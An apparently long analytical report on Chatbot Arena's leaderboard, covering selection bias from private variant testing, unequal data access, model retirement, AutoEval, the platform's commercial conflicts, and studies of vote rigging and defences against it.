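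The 95% confidence interval on a published score doesn't account for the provider having picked the best of many privately tested variants. Any single variant has a 2.5% chance of scoring so high by luck that its true score falls below its interval. Among 27 equally good variants, there is about a 50% chance that this happens to at least one. If the provider publishes only the highest score, the published interval would therefore miss the true score about half the time.

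The calculation assumes that the variants' errors are independent, which is reasonable on Arena, where different voters judge each variant on different prompts. But on a fixed test, all variants answer the same questions, and closely related ones tend to make the same mistakes. Yang and Chen calculated in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) that 27 related variants on such a test count as only 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how alike they are.

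Some of this inflation occurs without any private testing, because ranking models by noisy scores puts lucky ones near the top. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimated that the best scores on 14 fixed benchmarks were 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points too high. For SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, the estimate was 0.9 points, and seven of the 13 increases in that test's record in 2025 were smaller than that. The paper corrects for this inflation by resampling the results of every model on the leaderboard, which outsiders can't do for variants they never see.

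### How large the gain is

The two sides roughly agree on the gain from testing equal variants. Arena estimated about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. Singh and colleagues estimated 17.7 points for the same case, using an approximation that overestimates the gain for numbers this small. The exact calculation in the table gives 14.3 points.

Their main dispute is over variants that differ in quality. Arena understood the paper to claim a gain of 100 points or more, based on a simulation. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, its technical reply, Arena objected that the simulation didn't use the Bradley–Terry model. It drew random scores from a bell curve centered on 1200 and plotted the highest, so the size of the gain depended entirely on the width of the curve, which the researchers had picked arbitrarily.

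The second version of the paper describes a simulation that generates battles and fits Bradley–Terry scores to them, but it reports two different figures for the gain from testing multiple variants. A summary box gives about 100 points from testing 10 variants, while the main text and an appendix give about 50 points from testing 20. These figures can't both come from the same simulation, because testing more variants can't reduce the expected maximum score. The 100-point figure may be left over from the earlier version.

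The two figures imply very different amounts of variation among a developer's models. If the measured scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 50 points from 20 variants requires a standard deviation of about 27 points. A gain of 100 points from 10 variants requires 65, more than twice the gap between first and twelfth place in late November 2026. The final candidates for a single release are unlikely to differ that much. A standard deviation of 27 is more plausible, but it is still an assumption, so Arena's objection applies to the lower figure too.

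Singh and colleagues also ran two tests on the live site in March 2025. In one, they submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small Cohere model, without telling Arena that the copies were the same. One scored 1052 (+21/−22) and the other 1069 (+19/−23), and four other models ranked between them. They used only two copies to avoid wasting voters' time.

Arena replied that the intervals overlap, so the result is no evidence that the scores differ by more than ordinary noise. That is true, because the models were the same. But a provider could have published 1069 and withheld 1052. The higher score is 8.5 points above the average of the two, slightly more than the gain of about 6 points that the formula gives for two equal variants with this many votes.

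For the other test, the team submitted two versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B. Both were candidates for release based on Cohere's internal tests, and each beat the other on some benchmarks. They scored 1059 (+18/−23) and 1097 (+29/−25), and nine other models ranked between them. The 38-point difference is probably partly real, but given the margins of error, the true difference could be anywhere from about 5 to 75 points. Two versions of one model are also too few to estimate how much 27 versions of another would vary.

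*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) estimated the gain by resampling 4,676 real Arena battles. Publishing the best of 27 variants raised the score by 32, 45 or 56 points, depending on how the evaluation was configured. These figures are high partly because the sample was small. The median model has 3,464 votes when it joins the live leaderboard, and if each variant had that many, the formula for equally strong variants would give a gain of about 12 points.

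### What fresh votes remove

Arena's best argument is that it keeps collecting votes after a model's release. The new votes don't depend on the model's early luck, so they dilute its effect on the score. Suppose a variant scores 20 points too high after 1,200 votes. If Arena adds 2,000 new votes and weights all votes equally, the expected excess falls to 7.5 points. After 10,000 new votes, it is about 2 points. Discarding the pre-release votes would remove the expected excess completely.

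New votes don't remove a real advantage, however. Suppose the true scores of 27 variants have a standard deviation of 20 points, and each measurement has a standard error of 10. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(20² + 10²), or 22.4 points, and the best will be about 45 points above the family's average. The true differences account for four fifths of the variance in the measured scores, so on average 36 of those 45 points are real, and the other 9 are luck that new votes will eventually remove.

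Singh and colleagues count the whole gain from publishing only the best-scoring variant as bias, and warn that collecting more votes won't eliminate it. Arena accepts only the part due to chance as bias. It argues in *Feedback on Figure 7* that finding the better variant is a service, since "helping select the best model is part of a benchmark's job".

Arena is right that a released model's score accurately reflects how much its voters prefer that model, once the effects of luck have averaged out. The score is less useful for comparing companies. A company that entered only one model may have had a better variant that it never tested, so part of a rival's lead may come from testing more variants.

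It also matters why voters preferred the winning variant. Suppose half of the true variance between the variants comes from qualities that people value everywhere, such as clear explanations, and half comes from things that mainly impress voters in Arena battles, such as emoji. Picking the winner on Arena raises both halves equally because both win votes, so 18 of the selected variant's 36 points of real advantage are worth nothing to people who use the model elsewhere. Style control would remove only the part of those 18 points that is due to length and the formatting it measures.

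New votes might not have removed the advantage that the experimental version of Maverick had. Its voters apparently liked long, cheerful answers, and more voters of the same kind would probably have liked them too. The Decoder quotes Arena as saying that if testing helps models "optimize for millions of people's preferences, that's a positive thing". That depends on whether people want the same qualities in a model they use every day as they vote for on the site.

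### Who was allowed to test

Singh and colleagues accused Arena of having an unstated policy that let a few favored providers test many variants. Arena answered that its rules on unreleased models had been public since 1 March 2024. It said that any provider could submit as many variants as the site had room for, and that large labs submitted more because they developed more models. It also said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI.

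The Cohere figure shows that Arena accepted requests from a smaller company, but not that smaller companies knew they could ask. According to the audit, Cohere had never tested a private variant before this period, and the four it entered on the main board were for the researchers' own experiments. In the same reply, Arena promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that all providers could test multiple variants. The earlier rules covered the testing of unreleased models but were evidently not explicit on this point.

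### The rules in 2026

Arena had made that change by 8 September 2025, the date of LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy*. The version dated 30 April 2026 keeps the same procedure for private variants. Arena gives each variant its own anonymous label and collects votes until the variant's rating is stable, which takes at least 1,000 votes, or until the provider withdraws it. Arena then shares the results privately with the provider and removes the variant from the site. Providers may test several variants, "subject to our system's constraints".

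If a provider later releases a model that it tested privately, Arena marks the score as preliminary until the model has received enough fresh votes. In its reply to the audit, Arena had planned to do this only when a provider had tested more than 10 models in parallel, and to require 2,000 fresh votes. Arena instead adopted a rule that covers every privately tested model, without specifying how many fresh votes are needed or whether votes from before the release still count. If they do, fresh votes will shrink the part of the score that came from luck but not remove it.

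The 2026 policy also addresses the Llama 4 problem. The leaderboard includes only models that the public can use, except for models that Arena's users can try before their official release. The provider must publicly promise to release such a model within two weeks and confirm in writing that the released model will be identical. If the released model differs, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until Arena has tested the public version. These rules would have kept the experimental Maverick off the leaderboard unless Meta had released that version too.

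Another, undated version of the policy is probably later, since it also covers Arena's agent mode. It keeps the same procedure for private variants and adds that access to a listed model must be global. It also omits a sentence that had allowed providers of public models to choose a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message. A provider could use a system prompt to give its model a more appealing style on Arena than it has elsewhere.

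Arena has met some of the audit's demands but not the main ones. As the audit asked, all providers now have the same written permission to test, and Arena keeps a public list of retired models. The main demands from Singh and colleagues were that Arena permanently publish every variant's score and set a strict public limit on private variants, for which they suggested three at a time. Arena still lets providers keep the results to themselves and has set no fixed limit. A provider can withdraw a private variant at any time, but once Arena starts testing a public model, nobody can stop the test or withhold the score.

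The policy doesn't require anyone to disclose how many variants a provider tested, either. Willison had asked for a footnote beside each leading model with that number and the scores of its unreleased variants. Yang and Chen would add a record showing that the provider fixed its list of candidates before seeing any results. Otherwise a provider could keep making new variants in response to the votes, which would invalidate a simple correction for the number of candidates.

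Without these numbers, outsiders can still calculate how many hidden variants a developer could have tested before a published lead stopped being statistically significant. In mid-November 2026, for example, the top model on the text leaderboard had a convincing lead over the third-placed model if its developer had tested only one variant. If the developer had picked the best of ten equally good variants and Arena had collected no fresh votes since, the lead would fail the usual 5% significance test. Many leads lack statistical support even before allowing for hidden variants. Yang and Chen found this for 391 of the 394 leads they checked between neighboring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which uses fixed tests.

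Developers have continued to test models this way. According to Wikiwand's *Arena (AI platform)*, OpenAI's GPT-5 appeared on Arena as "summit" before its release, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image appeared as "Nano Banana". Arena also sells private testing. Its paid evaluation service lets labs try unreleased models on the same users whose votes produce the public rankings, according to Sacra. Customers might be less willing to pay if Arena published every result, which gives the company a commercial reason to resist the audit's main demand.

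## Unequal exposure and training on arena votes

Each battle gives data to the companies behind the two models. The site sends the user's prompt to both models, and a company that runs its own model can keep every prompt it receives, whether or not the user votes. By June 2026 Arena had counted more than eight conversations for every vote. The prompts show developers what Arena's users ask for, but developers learn which answers users preferred only if Arena shares the votes.

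In the April 2026 text of its policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena says it gives conversation data to providers that test unreleased models, to help them improve those models.

A provider can collect more prompts by testing several private variants at once. When Singh and colleagues tested three variants instead of one, their share of prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. A developer's access to data also depends on who runs its model. In 2025, a developer whose model ran on another company's servers often had to rely on Arena's public releases or request 20% of the data from its model's battles.

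### Who received the data

Singh and colleagues estimated each provider's share of the data from the number of battles its models had appeared in. OpenAI had 20.4% and Google 19.2%, together slightly more than the combined share of all 124 open models in the audit.

| Type of model | Number of models | Share of data | Share of models retired or inactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | 119 | 61.4% | 80% |
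| Open-weight | 83 | 29.7% | 87.8% |
| Fully open-source | 41 | 8.9% | 89% |

On average, a proprietary model received about 1.4 times as much data as an open-weight one and 2.4 times as much as an open-source one, so part of the imbalance between the groups comes from the number of proprietary models. The imbalance between organizations is much larger. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together received 62.8% of the data, 68 times the combined share of the Allen Institute for AI, Stanford, Princeton, Berkeley and similar labs.

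Arena objected that the audit put open models' share of battles at 8.8%, while Arena's own statistics put it at 40.9%. The lower figure excludes open-weight models such as Meta's Llama. The two open groups in the table add up to 38.6%, so the two sides nearly agree on the amounts and mostly disagree about which models count as open. All of these shares indicate how much data a provider could have collected, not how much it kept or trained on.

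Arena decides how often each model appears. Singh and colleagues used battles their program had collected in early 2025 to find, for each provider, the largest share of a single day's battles that included any one of its models. That share was 34% for both OpenAI and Google, 22.0% for xAI, 17.9% for Meta and 3.3% for Reka. With about forty models in rotation, an even draw would have put each model in about 5% of battles.

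The peaks are rough estimates because the program entered only about 150 battles a day. Taking the highest of many noisy daily figures also exaggerates the peaks, especially for companies with many models, but noise could hardly account for the whole difference between 5% and 34%.

Arena replied that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give users a better experience. This is sensible for a free chat site, but it also gives the leading companies the most data, which may help them stay ahead. The adaptive rule in Arena's 2024 paper would instead favor pairs of models with the least certain results, but Singh and colleagues saw no evidence that Arena was using it.

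Under the 2026 policy, public models typically have an equal chance of appearing, with increases for new and leading ones. Chen and colleagues note that the weights keep changing as models come and go. At least one model in every battle must be public, and at least 20% of battles must be between two public models. Private variants can therefore appear in up to 80% of battles and receive up to 40% of all the prompts that Arena sends out. That limit is generous, though the real share may be far lower. Arena also says that its reweighting keeps the scores unbiased however often each model appears, but even if it does, it doesn't change who receives the prompts.

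### Retired models

A model stops collecting data when Arena takes it out of battles. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing by the spring of 2025, while Arena's public code listed only 47 as retired. They describe all 205 as silently removed, but that count probably includes some of the 47, because the last column of the table covers both officially retired and inactive models and also adds up to about 205.

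At the time, Arena could retire a model after 3,000 votes if its series had two newer members "and/or" if more than three providers offered strictly better models at the same or a lower price. Singh and colleagues complained that nobody could audit this rule, because it didn't define a series and prices vary between hosting services. They wanted Arena to retire the bottom 30% of models in each of the three groups instead, so that open models would not disappear faster than proprietary ones.

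Arena promised to mark retired models clearly, and it now records them in a public list. It did not adopt the quota. The current policy no longer includes the threshold of 3,000 votes, and it now mentions newer models in a series and cheaper, better rivals only as examples of why Arena might retire a model. As a result, outsiders have even less basis for predicting or disputing a decision.

Retiring models can also distort the scores of those that remain, because the scores are still fitted to old votes while the mix of prompts changes. For example, the share of prompts in Russian rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A model that was good at Russian but retired early would have had little chance to benefit from this increase.

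Singh and colleagues simulated the effect of retiring a model, using four models and two kinds of task. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first task but only 20% of the time on the second. Early battles used mostly the first task and later ones mostly the second. In a simplified version where each half uses only one task, B wins 55% of its battles with D if D stays throughout, which gives B a lead of 35 rating points. If D retires halfway, only the first half counts, and B's lead is 382 points. In the full simulation, retiring D changed the order of the models, placing B and C too high and A and D too low.

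Retirements could also leave two groups of models with no battles between them, and the votes would then contain no information about the gap between the groups. The fit would also fail if one group had won every battle against the other, because moving the groups further apart would always improve it. In a second simulation, with seven models and 2,000 battles, the fit recovered the true order when every pair could meet but got the bottom four wrong when only some pairs could.

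Neither simulation uses real votes, and a swing from 90% to 20% is extreme. A complete break in comparisons between older and newer models also seems unlikely as long as each new model is compared with some older ones before they are retired. The slow change in prompts is harder to dismiss because the audit found it on the real site. Reweighting existing votes can't fully correct for this change, because retired models get no votes on the new prompts.

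### Does training on the data raise scores?

To test how useful arena data is, Singh and colleagues trained a small Cohere model three times, changing only the mixture of training examples. Arena battles made up 0%, 30% and 70% of the examples in the three runs. The rest came from Cohere's own collection of instructions, mathematics, code and multilingual text. Each run had the same number of steps, and the team did not tune the settings for the best result.

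| Arena data in the mixture | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts. LMSYS (2024) built it by sorting 200,000 Arena prompts into more than 4,000 topics and selecting high-quality prompts from across them. A language model judges the answers instead of people. In this experiment, GPT-4o compared each answer with one from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and the model trained on the most Arena data tied with Llama.

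The audit's abstract gives the rise from 23.5% to 49.9% as a relative gain of up to 112%. Arena replied that a static test with an AI judge and no human labels is not representative of its leaderboard, so the result is not evidence of a gain there. Singh and colleagues had chosen ArenaHard because its rankings correlate at 98.6% with Arena's. But a test can rank existing models correctly and still exaggerate the progress of a model trained on prompts from the same source. On Arena's scale, the rise would equal about 200 points, nearly eight times the gap between first and tenth place in late November 2026. Leading models are very unlikely to gain that much from Arena data, because their makers already train them on large amounts of other conversation data.

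Some advantage is still plausible, because Arena's prompts are unusual in ways a developer can learn. One released sample of 33,000 conversations has dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none that mention Chaucer. Prompts also recur from month to month. Of the prompts Arena sent to Cohere's models in December 2024, 7.3% reappeared word for word in January 2025, or 9% counting close paraphrases. A company with one month's prompts therefore already has some of the next month's. It can train on them directly, use them to decide how much code or mathematics to include in training, or generate similar examples.

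Singh and colleagues think their estimate is conservative, since large providers may have five to ten times as much Arena data as the study used. That could be right for a company without a popular chatbot. But OpenAI and Google already see what their own users ask, so they may learn more about Arena from its prompts than about people in general.

The flat MMLU scores are weaker evidence than the audit suggests. Singh and colleagues take them as a sign that the gains don't carry over to uses outside Arena. But practice at answering chat requests probably wouldn't improve a multiple-choice score much, even if it made the model more useful to everyone. A better test would have been to let people who don't use Arena try the three models and say which one they preferred.

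### Scores before anyone votes

A developer with enough votes can also train a reward model to judge answers in place of voters. Arena now does this itself with AutoEval, introduced on 30 July 2026, which gives a new model a provisional score on the day of its release. Its reward model, trained on millions of Arena votes, gives each answer to a prompt a single number. The Bradley–Terry formula turns the difference between two answers' numbers into a probability that one beats the other.

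To score a new model, Arena takes real prompts from recent battles and other models' answers to them. The new model answers the same prompts, and the reward model estimates how likely each of its answers is to win. Arena counts these probabilities as fractional votes and combines them with people's votes on the other models to calculate the score. This takes less than an hour. Arena labels the result "AutoEval" and updates it once enough people have voted.

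Arena tested AutoEval by training a reward model on votes up to the end of April 2026 and scoring every model released afterwards. The rank correlation with the scores from human votes was above 0.98. High correlations are easier to reach when models differ widely, so the results for pairs are more informative. Among more than 40 models, AutoEval picked the better of two over 90% of the time when their true scores differed by more than 10 points, and every time when they differed by more than 15. This is accurate enough to place most new models, but not to separate adjacent models at the top of the leaderboard, where first and second place were seven points apart in late November.

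AutoEval predicts how Arena's voters would vote, so its predictions reflect their preferences, including any preference for long answers. Arena also has to keep retraining it because those preferences and the models change.

AutoEval makes a larger difference to developers who want a high rank. Testing 27 private variants with 1,200 votes each takes 32,400 votes. Arena suggests using AutoEval to shortlist models from a large pool before a full test with people, which would make it practical to compare hundreds. Suppose the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points and AutoEval is typically off by 5. The best of 100 variants would then score about 52 points above the average, and about 49 of those points would be a real advantage with Arena's voters. With 27 variants and 1,200 votes each, the real advantage was 36 points. Choosing variants with a reward model could therefore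 involve less luck than choosing them by votes, and fit the released model more closely to Arena voters' preferences.

Training a model directly against such a score is riskier than using the score to choose between finished models. If the reward model overrates some quality, training tends to exaggerate that quality. Scoring more answers doesn't help, because the reward model repeats the same mistake. The 0.98 correlation comes from models whose makers had not, as far as anyone knows, optimized them for AutoEval, and it could fall if they began to. Human votes are still needed as a check. In an earlier study, Arena's researchers tuned a language model against several reward models and then had the site's users judge the results.

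### Selling evaluations to the companies on the board

Arena earns some of its money from the companies it ranks. Its paid service, AI Evaluations, began in September 2025 and sells detailed evaluations to AI labs, other businesses and developers. Customers also get what LMArena calls "representative samples of feedback data" and guaranteed delivery times. Sacra says labs pay based on how many battles, votes and prompts they use, and compares Arena to Nielsen, which measures television audiences. It also points out that Arena's evaluators work for free, while rivals pay people to judge answers.

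In its January funding announcement, LMArena (2026) named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies using its evaluations to improve their models. It also reported more than $30 million in annualized revenue (what it would earn in a year at its current rate), a figure that reached $100 million in June. In *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, Constantin (2026) notes that the chief executive acknowledges this income depends on how much customers use the service and is not recurring. In October, investors put in another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

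The title of TechCrunch's *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks* describes a potential conflict of interest. A company that depends on a few large labs for revenue has a reason to keep them happy, particularly if they can cut their spending at any time. It could do so without changing any votes, for example by giving customers' new models more battles.

Angelopoulos denies that money affects the rankings. In Latent Space's *[State of Evals] LMArena's $1.7B Vision*, he calls the public leaderboard a charity and says that companies can't pay to add or remove a model. Arena has promised to evaluate all public models by the same method regardless of its commercial interests, and to offer flexible prices to nonprofits and makers of open-weight models. It publishes its ranking code and some of its votes, and since February 2026 it has funded independent academic research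 on evaluation. It also has a strong commercial reason to be honest, since labs would have little use for a ranking that nobody believed. Cadena 3's *La plataforma de IA Arena alcanza una valoración de 3.1 mil millones* reports that when Arena raised money in October, it said the world needs a neutral third party to measure AI and that it was taking on that role.

None of the critics has shown that Arena changed a score for a customer. But its promises cover how it treats finished models, and a customer can benefit while its model is still in training. A lab that buys evaluations learns where Arena's users prefer its rivals and receives samples of their feedback. It can use both to train a model that will win more votes under the same rules as everyone else's. One of Arena's investors, Bucky Moore of Lightspeed, said in LMArena's 2025 funding announcement that its data had become "an indispensable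 ingredient to how frontier labs improve their products". If he is right, buying evaluations can help a lab rank higher even if Arena never changes a score.

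## Vote manipulation and defences against it

Arena's rules allow a company to train its models on feedback it bought from Arena. Someone could break the rules, however, by voting for a favorite model regardless of the answers. Arena's basic protection against this is to hide the models' names until after the vote.

### Why hidden names are weak protection

A program can learn to recognize a language model by the wording, length and layout of its answers. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, trained simple programs on sample answers from 22 models. With the most revealing prompts, a program was more than 95% accurate at telling whether an answer came from a particular model, compared with 50% for guessing. Using length alone, accuracy was roughly 70%.

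Identifying a model is easier than identifying an anonymous human author, because the voter chooses the question and the list of possible authors is short. Arena discards votes when an answer names its model, but it can't remove the model's style. Developers could identify their own models even more easily, because they can record everything those models write.

### Two simulated attacks

The study's team, which included Angelopoulos and other Arena developers, told Arena about the weakness in August 2024. To measure the damage, the researchers built an offline copy of the leaderboard from about 1.7 million past votes. A simulated attacker repeatedly started battles, voted for the target model whenever the program recognized it, and skipped the other battles. The program was right 95% of the time. The researchers recalculated the ranking after every 1,000 battles.

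| Target model | Change in rank | Rigged votes | Battles started |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (experimental) | 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 3rd to 1st | 1,668 | 110,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| LLaMA 13B | 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

Raising one of the top five models by a single place took between 322 and 1,236 votes. Models that already had many votes were generally harder to move.

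The attacker needed far more battles than votes because each model appeared in only about 1.5% of the simulated battles. On the live site in early 2025, the average was about 5%. At that rate, the 696 votes for Gemini would have taken about 14,000 battles instead of 45,000.

Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found a way to also use battles that don't include the target model. The Bradley–Terry fit estimates all the scores together, so a vote can affect models that weren't in the battle. For example, if the target is just behind model B, a vote against B helps the target, whichever model B faced.

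This team also tested attacks offline using about 1.7 million past votes. In the setting most favorable to the attacker, where it knew every model's name, 20,000 rigged votes raised the target by about four places on average if the attacker used only the target's own battles, and by about ten if it used every battle. The target still rose five or six places when it never appeared in a battle. Adding 100,000 honest votes from other users reduced the target's gain by only about one place.

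The paper's abstract says that "hundreds" of votes can improve a model's rank, but its experiments used about 2,000 per place gained. That 2,000 isn't comparable with the 696 votes in the first study, because Min and colleagues count every battle the attacker enters, while the first study counts only votes on the target. The targets were small models such as Vicuna 7B and Llama 2 13B, so the results are weak evidence about what it would take to reach first place.

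Neither team cast rigged votes on the live site. Min and colleagues came closest when they collected 360 answers from three models through Arena's side-by-side mode, which doesn't affect the rankings. Their program correctly identified the model behind 328 of them (91%). Models can therefore be recognised from real Arena answers, but nobody has shown that thousands of rigged votes would get past Arena's checks.

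If rigged votes did get past the defences, a small number could change the order of two closely ranked models. If all votes had equal weight, about 240 to 300 rigged wins for the runner-up would have erased the four-point lead at the top of the text board in mid-November 2026. Because the leader had far fewer votes, 40 or 50 rigged losses for it would have had the same effect.

### Making an attack more expensive

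Huang, Nasr and colleagues don't expect any defence to stop an attacker with enough money, who could simply hire people to vote. They aim to raise the price, which they break down as follows:

cost = accounts × price per account + battles × price per battle + cost of the recognition program

With no defences, an attacker needs only one account and battles are free, so the only expense is the program, which cost about $440. A limit on battles per account makes the attacker open more accounts. At 100 battles per account, the 45,000 battles in the Gemini example would take 450 accounts. Requiring logins makes each account more expensive because it needs its own email address or phone number. A CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to stop bots, adds an expense to every battle.

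Arena could also refuse repeated prompts. The researchers estimate that preparing the program for each new prompt would cost an attacker about $2.20, or $99,000 for 45,000 battles. But that estimate may be much too high, because Min and colleagues raised their targets' ranks using prompts their program had not been prepared for.

Defences against vote manipulation also affect honest users. Requiring people to log in may change the questions they ask, which would change what the leaderboard measures. A strict limit on voting would cut off the enthusiasts who supply a large share of the votes.

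By January 2025, Arena had bot protection from Cloudflare, limits on how fast people could vote, and a system for detecting malicious users. Huang, Nasr and colleagues reported that logins and Google's reCAPTCHA were still "being integrated", so it is unclear whether people must now log in for their votes to count. Arena's newer filters target repeated prompts and users who try to make a model reveal its identity. They would not catch someone who recognizes models by style and keeps changing the prompt.

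### Looking for unusual voters

Arena can also look for people whose votes don't resemble anyone else's. The founding paper by Chiang, Zheng and colleagues proposed a test that compares each vote with earlier votes on the same two models. Suppose a user prefers B to A, and 9 of 100 earlier voters did too. The test gives the vote a p-value, a measure of how surprising it would be from an ordinary voter:

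p = (1 + 9) / (1 + 100) = 0.099

One odd vote is weak evidence, so the test adds up −2 × ln(p) over all the user's votes. Ordinary votes add about 2 on average, and this one adds 4.6. Twenty votes as unusual as this would total 93, well above the threshold of about 60 in the stricter of the paper's two settings. The test checks the total at five random moments in the user's first 100 votes, so that an attacker can't prepare for the check.

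The researchers tried it on 25 normal users and 25 they had picked out by hand as anomalous, for example because the user sent "hi" a hundred times.

| Setting | Anomalous users caught | Normal users wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 13 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Loose | 21 of 25 | 8 of 25 |

The paper gives a true positive rate of 90%, but that matches the share of flagged users who were anomalous at the strict setting (13 of 14). At that setting, the test caught only about half of the anomalous users. Catching most of them meant also flagging almost a third of the normal users. The anomalous users were mostly spammers, and someone quietly promoting one model would be harder to find. The test also tended to miss spammers who behaved normally part of the time.

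Both 2025 teams found that a related test caught a simulated attacker who voted at random whenever the target model was absent, but could miss one who followed the public ranking in those battles. Huang, Nasr and colleagues suggest publishing slightly altered scores, so that anyone copying the ranking would also copy the errors. Larger alterations exposed more attackers but made the published ranking less accurate.

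Min and colleagues tried discarding surprising votes instead of suspicious users. When they dropped every vote against a model that had more than a 70% chance of winning, the attacker's gain fell from about ten places to six or seven. This would do Arena more harm than good, because honest voters produce upsets too, and removing those votes would make strong models look unbeatable against weak ones.

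### Are expert votes harder to overturn?

Huang, Shen and colleagues asked how many votes someone would have to delete to change the top-ranked model. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, extended the question to reversing and adding votes, and applied it to seven datasets. They estimated how much each possible change would narrow the gap at the top, made the most effective changes first, and refitted the scores to check the result. They stopped once the changes reached 5% of the dataset.

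| Dataset | Comparisons | Reversals needed to change first place | Additions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 3 | 9 |
| Arena, AI judge | 49,938 | 6 | 21 |
| Vision Arena | 29,849 | 25 | more than 5% |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 12 | more than 5% |
| MT-Bench, expert votes | 3,355 | 46 | more than 5% |
| Professional basketball | 109,892 | 15 | 55 |
| Professional tennis | 278 | 3 | 9 |

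These counts are not true minimums. On the main Arena dataset, Oyarhoseini and colleagues changed first place with five deletions, while Huang, Shen and colleagues did it with two.

MT-Bench, whose 58 voters were mostly graduate students, needed the most reversals of any dataset despite being the second smallest. As in the deletion test, the small number of models may explain this as much as the expert voters do. MT-Bench is only slightly ahead of the main Arena dataset (0.662 versus 0.656) in the paper's overall robustness score, which also covers the rest of the ranking and the confidence intervals.

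An outsider can add votes to Arena but can't reverse other people's, so the last column is the most relevant to vote rigging. Some crowd-voted boards did well by that measure too. For example, adding 5% more votes (almost 1,500) was not enough to change first place on Vision Arena.

Leaderboard operators can limit manipulation to some extent by changing the published order only when the evidence is clear. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues counted a change in order only if the two models' confidence intervals did not overlap in the new order, it took 13 times as many alterations on average to produce one.

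### How many bad votes a ranking survives

Ordinary confidence intervals assume that every vote is genuine. *Certified Corruption Budgets* (Khosravi and Huo, October 2026) proposes publishing a certificate with each claim that one model is better than another. The certificate gives the number of corrupted votes up to which the claim still holds. The chance that a false claim ever gets such a certificate is at most 5%, even if attackers watch the certificates and time their votes to do the most damage.

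In Arena's votes up to August 2024, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3 8B met in 14,858 battles, more than any other pair. The larger model won about 5,042 and lost about 2,755, and the rest were ties. One test of whether the larger model is better uses an imaginary gambler, who starts with $1 and bets 3% of the current total on that model in each battle. A win multiplies the money by 1.03, a loss multiplies it by 0.97, and a tie changes nothing. If the larger model were no better than the smaller one, the gambler would have at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20.

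The logarithm of the gambler's final total is

5,042 × ln(1.03) + 2,755 × ln(0.97) = 65.1

which is an astronomical sum of money. A forged win can multiply the total by at most 1.03, so the number of forged wins that could explain everything above $20 is

(65.1 − ln 20) / ln(1.03) ≈ 2,101

Turning a loss into a win does about twice as much damage, because it removes a factor of 0.97 and adds one of 1.03. The claim therefore still holds after about 1,035 votes are reversed.

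Khosravi and Huo certify slightly smaller numbers, 2,056 forged votes or 1,009 reversed ones, because they spread the gambler's money over 14 stakes, since nobody knows the best one in advance. These figures also assume that the larger model's chance of winning didn't change over time. Without that assumption, the claim still holds with up to 1,940 forged votes.

| Claim | Votes on the pair | Forged votes it survives | Reversed votes it survives |
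|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B beats Llama 3 8B | 14,858 | 2,056 | 1,009 |
| Claude 3 Opus beats Llama 3 70B | 11,971 | 1,053 | 517 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet beats Claude 3 Haiku | 6,751 | 214 | 104 |
| Claude 3 Opus beats GPT-4-0125-preview | 7,190 | 11 | 5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) beats Claude 3 Opus | 6,470 | no certificate | no certificate |

The certificates are strongest for rankings that few people would doubt. GPT-4o's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the best models at the time, survived 53 forged votes when Khosravi and Huo considered that pair alone. When they certified the whole leaderboard at once, which requires stronger evidence for each pair, that lead got no certificate. Only 613 claims did, although 3,926 possible claims concerned models that had been compared directly in the period they studied.

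They also simulated attacks on three close pairs of models by adding a burst of forged votes for the slightly weaker model in each pair. With 400 forged votes, a leaderboard that kept recalculating an ordinary 95% interval declared the weaker model better in practically every run. With the certificates, this happened in at most about 2% of runs.

A certificate counts votes, not people, so 2,056 votes is reassuring only if fake votes are hard to cast. It also uses only the direct votes between two models, so forged votes on other pairs can't affect it, but they can still change the Arena scores.

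### Evidence of real manipulation

In January 2025 Arena said that it knew of no attempts to manipulate the leaderboard. This is weak evidence, because the attacks most likely to succeed look like ordinary voting. Outsiders can't check the claim because, as Khosravi and Huo point out, logs of real attacks are not public.

An anonymous forum user has claimed to be rigging votes and suggested that companies such as Google must be doing the same, which a Google employee denied. Arena replied that a simple script would not get past its protections, but other users objected that Arena had not checked the claim.

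Developers have a motive to manipulate votes because a high rank brings publicity, and prediction markets that settle on Arena ranks give a motive to people with no connection to any developer. A bettor would need to change the order only until the market settles. The simulations suggest that this could be cheap if the votes got past the platform's defences, but none of the studies documents a case of anyone doing it.

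## Whether votes track correctness and helpfulness

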